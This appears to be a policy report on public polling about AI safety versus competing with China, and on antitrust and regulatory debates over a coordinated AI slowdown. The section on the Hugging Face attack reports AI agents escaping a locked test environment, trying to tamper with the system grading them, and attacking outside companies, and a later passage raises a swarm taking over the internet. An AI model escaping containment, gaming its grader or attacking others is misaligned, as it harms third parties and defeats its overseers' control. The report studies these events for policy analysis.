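The first three questions make caution seem to have few drawbacks. Someone can want safe, responsible AI and still expect America to stay ahead, so respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos question didn't have to make much of a choice. Gallup did mention slower development, but it paired data security with AI safety, so someone who cared only about privacy would probably have chosen the rules. Fox News gave China as a reason for speed but didn't say that a careful country would fall behind.

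Only Public First told people that caution might mean losing to China, and they split almost evenly. In the King's College London survey, a majority of Britons supported regulating AI firms closely even if that slowed development. The wording probably explains much of the difference in results, though the two surveys also asked about different policies.

Two American polls asked people to weigh the risk of falling behind China, with different results. In a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026, a majority still chose stricter rules, and more Republicans supported the rules than opposed them (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). But in a Politico poll in September, Americans were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy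 humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). People may accept "stricter rules" more easily than "slowing down" because rules don't obviously delay anything.

Poll sponsors' interests don't seem to explain the public's preference for safety. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll that found more support for guardrails than for staying ahead of China. A coalition of artists' organisations that want more rules for AI companies paid for that poll. But the largest majority for safety came from a Gallup poll whose sponsor wants America to win the race.

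The news may have pushed the September figures up. Amodei had just called for slower development, and 69% of respondents said in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. In the same poll, 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. But Gallup and Fox News had found large majorities in favor of caution well before then.

### How much do Americans want to lead?

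Polls put the share of Americans who think leading in AI is important between 43% and 79%, mostly because pollsters count different answers as "important". Gallup's figure was 79%. Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults a similar question in June 2026 for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), and 43% called American leadership extremely or very important. Another 34% called it somewhat important, which brings the total to 77%, almost the same as Gallup's result.

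RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 people rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. RAND took this as "a resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a contest the country must win. But RAND didn't ask what people would give up to win, and some who rated leadership highly might rate safety even higher.

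When people can rate several aims, they rate leading in AI well below safety. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

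Republicans and Democrats differ, but less than their leaders' speeches suggest. Pew found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important. The gap by age was larger, with 56% of people aged 65 and over saying so, compared with 26% of those under 30. Yet majorities of both parties told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly, including 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats.

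CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll of 2,051 adults, taken on 16–18 September, in which Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Both wishes can be met if China slows down too, or if the United States has a large enough lead to give some of it up.

### Who do people think is ahead?

The best American AI models are probably six to nine months ahead of China's, but many Americans don't know this. Pew found that 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the United States was, while 18% called them equal and 33% weren't sure. People who think China is ahead may expect a slowdown to leave the United States even further behind.

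Another 2026 poll, by Public First, found almost the opposite. According to Futurism, 51% of Americans said the United States was leading, 24% said China was, and 25% didn't know. Those answers don't include a tie, but that can't explain the whole difference. Even if everyone who told Pew that the countries were equal, and the extra 8% who weren't sure, had chosen the United States, its share would have been only 38%. The two polls must also have differed in their wording or in whom they reached.

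Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and respondents in 11 of them put China ahead in AI, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. Even in Canada, 40% chose China and 27% chose the United States. But people trusted China less than they admired its technology.

### Opinion in China

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a survey of 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each person chose between two invented proposals at a time for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The researchers randomly varied whether a proposal favoured safety or innovation, governments or companies, and national or international rules. This let them estimate how much each feature affected people's choices without asking about it directly.

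Across the seven countries, people chose proposals that favoured safety 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance, although Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI in general.

People in five of the countries preferred international rules to national ones. Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules, which is discouraging for anyone who wants the two governments to agree on a slowdown. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that well-paid, highly educated people in managerial or professional jobs cared less about safety, relative to innovation, than everyone else. That may be one reason officials and executives sound more eager to move fast than the public.

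Other surveys also suggest that the Chinese public is fairly relaxed about AI. Researchers at University College London found attitudes "strikingly positive", with fewer than 10% of people worried that AI would reduce job openings, according to the South China Morning Post's *Less than 10% of Chinese public worried about AI destroying jobs* (2026). The Jamestown Foundation reported that in a 2024 survey of students at two elite Chinese universities, 43% opposed a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems and 35% supported one. These students may later build or regulate Chinese AI, but they aren't typical of the country. Some people may also hesitate to criticise a government priority in a survey.

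### Does talk of a race change people's minds?

Ordinary polls can't show whether Republicans care more about leading in AI because Trump keeps talking about it, or whether he talks about it because his voters already cared. To find out, researchers have to show a message about the AI race to some people, chosen at random, and not to others, which few have done.

The closest attempt came before ChatGPT. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults, and their chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the experiment. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read one of three short news articles:

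- A senior security official said the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the same warning and called for using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then rated two policies. One was to spend more on military AI, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages.

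The call to stay ahead of China barely changed either answer. Only the Musk article had a clear effect: Zhang and Dafoe report a 27% fall in agreement with military spending. The Hawking article contained the same warning but had no such effect, so the result may be partly due to Musk himself or to chance. Testing three articles on two policies gives six comparisons. If these were independent and no article had any effect, there would still be about a 26% chance of at least one passing the usual 5% significance test.

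A more basic limitation is that the comparison group had also read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment compared different messages about a race and couldn't test whether calling it a race matters. It did show that most people didn't see more military AI and cooperation with China as opposites. Support for one was almost unrelated to support for the other, with a correlation of −0.05.

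America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, concluded that the threat of China leading in AI can weaken support for restricting the technology, though people who favored fast development remained a minority. Comparing the polls above suggests the same, but they differ in so many ways that the comparison is weak evidence.

A pollster could test this cheaply by telling only a random half of the sample that caution might let China take the lead. With 2,000 people, the test would reliably detect a shift of about six percentage points, but it might miss the effect of hearing the message for years. Besides the paid influencer videos that Capelouto mentions, Americans have seen advertisements such as the full page that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought in The Washington Post in January 2025. Transformer reports that it was addressed to the new president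 and read "America Must Win the AI War".

### Fear of AI companies and fear of China

Pollsters have mostly asked about these two fears separately, so it is hard to tell which is stronger. Fear of China is common. In RAND's survey, 72% of people rated their concern about China leading the world in AI at 6 or more out of 10, including 38% who rated it at 10. People who knew more about AI were no more concerned, and RAND infers that the concern comes more from attitudes to China than from fear of the technology. Gallup found that 87% of Americans thought AI attacks by foreign governments were at least somewhat likely (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*).

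Americans don't trust AI companies to restrain themselves either. Only 16% told Gallup that each company should be allowed to write its own rules. But this result could reflect worry about careless companies as much as powerful ones.

In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) come closer to comparing the two fears. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, showing them statements by public figures without naming the speakers. Among voters nationally, 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI is working "to install a rich and powerful elite", while 35% agreed with David Sacks that the country should do everything it can to help its companies win, including removing red tape.

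Hawley's statement also describes AI as a threat to working people and to American ideals, so some people may have agreed with it because they feared for their jobs. The quotation from Sacks doesn't mention China. Toscano and Stone's publisher, the Institute for Family Studies, has also campaigned to preserve states' power to regulate AI. The result is better evidence that voters dislike helping AI companies than that they fear those companies more than they fear China.

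In Britain, only 9% of 2,344 adults trusted technology executives to act in the public interest on AI regulation, according to Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*. The website *UK AI Compass* reports that 63.5% want to rein in the "unchecked power" of the American technology billionaires behind AI. The second figure deserves less weight because the pollster's use of the word "unchecked" encourages people to agree.

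### The effect on Asian Americans

Talk of a race with China may also change how Americans treat one another. *Yellow Techno-Peril*, a 2024 article in the journal Big Data & Society, argues that American "AI arms race" rhetoric between 2017 and 2023 revived old racial fears. The phrase went from fewer than 300 Google results before 2016 to more than 50,000 in 2018. The article analyses the language of relevant news stories found through daily alerts in 2022 and 2023.

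Some of the language used about the AI race presents it as a clash of civilisations. An American general said in 2023 that his country had a "moral compass" because it was a Judeo-Christian society, and that not everybody had such a compass. A journalist traced China's advantage in AI to Confucius and wrote of its citizens' "docility".

The article compares this with the 1980s, when American carmakers were losing business to Japanese ones. In 1982 two Detroit car workers beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draftsman, to death and said they were out of work because of people like him. Chin wasn't Japanese and didn't make cars. Japan was a democracy and an American ally, so this hostility didn't depend on fear of a dictatorship or a military enemy.

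The more recent example is the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022 and was meant to catch economic spies. MIT Technology Review found that it grew to include almost any case with a connection to China, and that 88% of the people charged under it were of Chinese heritage. In 2021 three senators proposed denying Chinese nationals visas for graduate study in science and technology, but their bill failed. Many scientists of Chinese descent still feared being suspected after the programme ended.

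*Yellow Techno-Peril* documents the rhetoric and the harm but infers the link between them. Because the author selected stories for their relevance, the examples can't show how common such language is. The China Initiative covered far more than AI, and the government had reasons to worry about Chinese espionage regardless of any talk of an AI race. A programme against spying for China might also charge many people of Chinese heritage even if prosecutors were fair. The Initiative's spread from espionage to almost anything involving China is therefore better evidence of profiling than the fact that 88% of defendants were of Chinese heritage.

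Chin's killing shows that anger at a foreign competitor can lead to attacks on Americans who have nothing to do with it, but it can't tell us how much talk of an AI race adds to that danger. Researchers could measure this by showing a message about the AI race to a random half of a sample, then asking everyone in the sample for their views of Asian Americans. Whatever they find, it makes sense to criticise the Chinese government's policies without blaming Chinese culture, and to avoid treating people of Chinese descent as that government's agents, as the article advises.

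## Is a coordinated slowdown a safety measure or a cartel?

Most Americans told pollsters in September 2026 that slowing AI down would be good, and by then the heads of several leading AI companies were calling for a coordinated slowdown. People who fear a race see such an agreement as the way out of it, while people who fear concentrated control see it as the biggest companies in a market agreeing to compete less.

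### The Hugging Face attack and the employees' letter

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One was Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The agents were trying to raise their scores on a test of hacking ability, and they also tried to tamper with the system grading them. About 1,200 of them got out and hundreds attacked Hugging Face, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The damage was small, but Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some of its training.

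A week later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *Pacing* means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. The signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, thezvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

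### Three steps and five principles

Amodei went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Two things had changed his mind about slowing down. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm that was no better behaved but more capable could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

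1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

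*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the plan within hours.

On 30 November Amodei followed this with five principles for American legislation, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) sets out. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it. Evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to help develop its successor. And they would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

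The waiting period would matter most if recursive self-improvement became very fast. If a new generation of models takes six months to develop and work on the next one stops during the wait, a 90-day wait makes the cycle 50% longer. If AI had cut development to ten days, the same wait would make the cycle ten times as long. However fast the AI worked, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. In practice, an older model could continue the research during the wait, so the delay would slow development less than this. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, which would allow 26 generations a year, and it exempts safety research.

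Some critics think this is far too little. Representative Greg Casar responded to the November essay by promoting a bill he wrote with Senator Bernie Sanders, which would permanently ban superintelligence.

### "Go ahead"

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, replied to the September essay the next day. In a post that Townhall (2026) printed in full, he called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly at the frontier and told them to "go ahead" and slow down. He said they didn't need anyone's permission if their unreleased models frightened them. He also argued that they had selfish reasons to be careful, since a damaging cyberattack would expose them to lawsuits and customers dislike unpredictable models. If they insisted on regulation first, he wrote, it would look like a bid for *regulatory capture*, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it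 is meant to restrain.

Sacks is right that a company can slow down alone. OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic later postponed a training run by at least six weeks. But Google, which is close behind them, kept going. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and one of its executives spoke of "early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped for long, Google could pass them.

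Sacks also contradicted himself. He told the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended, then wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Such an agreement between two companies that dominate a market is what antitrust law exists to prevent, and it looks more suspicious the larger their market share.

His point about customers is only partly convincing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta similarly argued that people will never buy a dangerous product. But most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, so no customer could have refused to buy it.

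### Who would gain from slowing down?

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The regulations could keep newcomers out, and the exemption could let established firms stop competing with each other. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few companies with shared commercial interests shouldn't write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

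The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the fullest case for calling a coordinated slowdown a cartel. It argues that only rich companies could afford to comply with the rules, and that a joint slowdown would let developers cut their enormous spending without fear of being overtaken. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies each earn $30 billion in revenue a year and spend $25 billion of it on training to stay level with each other, leaving each with $5 billion. If they agree to halve their training spending, customers have no better alternative, so revenue stays the same and each company has $17.5 billion left.

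The companies would make that extra money whether they slowed down out of greed or fear, so it isn't evidence of their motive. They would also lose it if a third company kept improving its models and took their customers. A cartel and a sincere safety agreement therefore both need every serious rival to join and a way to catch cheats. This weakens the magazine's comparison with nineteenth-century railways, which lobbied for published prices so that none could secretly offer discounts. Amodei's evaluators would also help companies check on one another, but any agreement worth having would need something similar.

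The magazine's argument about open-weight models is stronger. Hugging Face wanted to use Claude to analyse the attack, but Claude's safeguards blocked the work, so the company used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model. Rules that made such models scarce would have left the victim worse off. Anthropic replies that it has "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (quoted in Willison, 2026). But it supports chip controls and limits on distillation, which would hurt the Chinese developers that release many of the best open models.

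Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a video start-up, worries more about the government. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The Trump administration had already tried to punish Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon, so officials could easily use a power to block models to punish a developer for something else. A good law would have to let developers quickly challenge an order blocking their models.

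### Ties between Anthropic and its evaluators

Sacks accused METR, which Amodei had named as a possible evaluator, of being "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative reports that Open Philanthropy partly funds METR, and that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

Karnofsky's job and marriage are public record. The funding claim is harder to judge because the magazine gives no amount or date and doesn't say that Karnofsky had any part in the grants. METR ought to disclose a connection like this, but the connection doesn't show that anyone influenced its findings. METR has also publicly embarrassed Anthropic, most recently by reporting how much evidence the company had cut from METR's November assessment.

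METR could publish only what Anthropic allowed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. He expects evaluators without that backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's fraudulent books. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, since someone who works beside Anthropic's engineers for a fifth of their salary will probably apply for a job there.

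The American Conservative adds that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If that is true, it is a more direct conflict of interest than a marriage. The fee would be well under 1% of Accenture's revenue, but the people doing the work would still know that a harsh report might lose their employer the contract.

Amodei's November plan addresses part of this criticism because it would require every frontier developer to have evaluators. Who chooses the evaluators and who can dismiss them matter just as much. Anthropic says it is still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the most lenient evaluator.

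### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal *per se*, meaning illegal whatever the justification. Courts judge most others by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

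Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a limit on output. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an argument very like Amodei's. An association of engineers had defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court answered that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that companies couldn't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

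Companies can still do a lot together, as this rough guide shows.

| What rivals agree to do | How American courts would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| Warn each other about attacks and failures | Lawful, and the authorities have said so for cybersecurity |
| Research safety together while each sets its own schedule | Usually lawful, with partial protection from a statute on joint research |
| Release no model until it passes a common safety test | Uncertain, but they might weigh the benefits against the harm |
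| Improve their models no faster than an agreed rate | Possibly illegal per se |

A limit on the rate of progress is harder to defend than a safety test because it holds back safe models as well as dangerous ones. Companies still compete under a common safety test, since one that gets better at safety can move faster than its rivals, but a limit on the rate of progress removes that advantage.

Antitrust specialists disagree about how much the companies' wording matters. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down, when they could have worked on common safety procedures and let slower releases follow, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that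 preventing a catastrophe increases output and that the law already protects such agreements. Rivals can also break the law by agreeing to be less careful. European carmakers were fined about $1 billion because they worked together on cleaner engines and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety, and said OpenAI had already been doing so with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had approached Congress and regulators about a much broader exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

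Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that they had agreed to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, and doesn't claim that the safety concerns are fake. The consumers treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as acceptance, and they cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They will have to prove that there was an agreement, which could be difficult because companies may lawfully reach the same decision separately, and Anthropic kept releasing new models that autumn.

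The November plan is legally much safer than the September one. If Congress imposes a waiting period, companies that obey it aren't conspiring, and American courts generally protect companies that lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors.

### Do the proposed rules favour large companies?

The charge of regulatory capture is easier to test against actual proposals. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which two U.S. House members from opposite parties introduced in July, divides developers into three tiers. Anthropic published its own framework in June, and The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists its thresholds.

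| Who is covered | Calculations used in training | Money threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: every frontier developer | Over 10²⁶ | None | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| FRONTIER Act: large developers | Over 10²⁶ | Over $50 million in revenue *and* at least $1 billion in AI spending, over 36 months | Publish a safety framework; hire an auditor every year |
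| FRONTIER Act: very large developers | Over 10²⁶ | Over $5 billion in revenue *and* at least $10 billion in AI spending, over 36 months | Have a licensed outside body assess safety continuously |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10²⁵ | Over $500 million in AI revenue *or* over $1 billion a year on AI research | Hire an independent evaluator; publish a risk report every six months |

Neither proposal would impose heavy paperwork on small start-ups. The bill's strictest duties apply only to very large companies. If anything, the bill is too lenient on newcomers. A laboratory that spent $20 billion but had no revenue wouldn't count even as a large developer, so it could build the most dangerous model in the world without publishing a safety framework. Officials may raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, so they couldn't reduce the 10²⁶ limit if better methods allowed dangerous models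 to be trained with less computation.

Critics have more to object to in Anthropic's framework than in the bill. A company that spends $1.5 billion a year on AI and has earned $1 billion over three years would need a yearly audit under the bill, but under Anthropic's framework it would face the same rules as Anthropic.

Large companies would also have a small advantage under the bill in finding an assessor. Those that already qualify as very large would get a year from the licensing of the first available assessor, while a company that grew past the threshold later might have only 90 days. The newsletter amuse on X warns that only a few organisations may get licences, and that a growing company could run out of money while it waits. The bill addresses this with a yearly official report on the market for assessors, which the newsletter calls useful but late. It suggests publishing waiting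 times and letting developers take their existing assessments to a new assessor.

The clearest benefit to the industry is a ban on new state rules about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). In return, the commerce secretary could suspend a model for an initial 45 days if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could also fine a company that disobeyed up to $10 million a day for each violation. The developer could demand a quick hearing and then go to court.

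In September someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. thezvi considers it weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act. The commerce department would need a court order to block a model. The draft defines catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, much as the FRONTIER Act does, so the Hugging Face attack wouldn't have counted. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that a power to halt models needs protection against abuse, and that the damage threshold came from California law. He also pointed out that the draft would let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, and would require reports when a model broke into outside systems.

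Critics mostly accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules that would crush its rivals. If thezvi is right, its draft looks more like an attempt to get mild rules for itself and protection from stricter state laws.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. It also sets no limit on the speed of development.

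The accord doesn't bind companies that didn't sign, so it can't shut out a newcomer. But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, so six companies could write rules that Congress later makes law. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

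Trump's signature wouldn't protect the companies if they used these meetings to agree on a limit to how fast they develop AI. In a 1940 case, oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol argued that federal officials knew of the scheme and approved. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress hadn't authorised the scheme.

### Could the companies be sincere?

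Sacks's challenge assumes that a company that was really worried would stop. But a sincere company in a prisoner's dilemma would keep racing while it lobbied for a rule that bound everyone, as Anthropic is doing. A company that wanted a cartel would do the same.

Firms that want a slowdown for safety would presumably accept losing some of their lead, while a cartel would want to hold back the competitors behind it too. Amodei says that Anthropic tries to propose rules that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). A speed limit on the most advanced models would do that, since smaller American developers could catch up while the leaders waited. Anthropic does want to hold back Chinese competitors, but that is as consistent with a sincere fear of authoritarian AI as with self-interest.

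Karpf believes Amodei means what he says, but thinks his commercial ambitions come first, because Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Even when a company's motives are mixed, Congress can take its warning seriously and let someone else set the thresholds, choose the evaluators and decide when a slowdown ends.

### A hotline is easier than a speed limit

A law that bound every American developer wouldn't bind Chinese ones. The United States would probably keep some of its lead through a moderate slowdown, but a long one would need China's cooperation. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed in his November essay.

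A hotline between Washington and Beijing needs little trust. If American AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese company, Washington would want Beijing to know quickly that it was an accident. The two governments could set up a hotline without agreeing on how fast to develop AI or letting anyone inspect their data centres.

A speed limit is much harder to check, because it governs what companies do with models they haven't released. Even inside one company, an evaluator would need reliable records of which model did which work. The exemption for safety research is another problem, since a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it better at research. A company could also release many small updates and claim that none was a new model.

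Six METR researchers have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its systems, so six people can directly check only a tiny part of it and would have to rely on automatic records and spot checks. Anthropic invited these researchers in, but inspectors from a rival country would need at least as much access, and neither government is likely to allow that.

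Even the hotline may carry less information than its designers hope. A useful report of an escaped agent has to explain what the agent was doing and how it got out, and those details would also reveal something to a rival about the model's abilities and the company's security.
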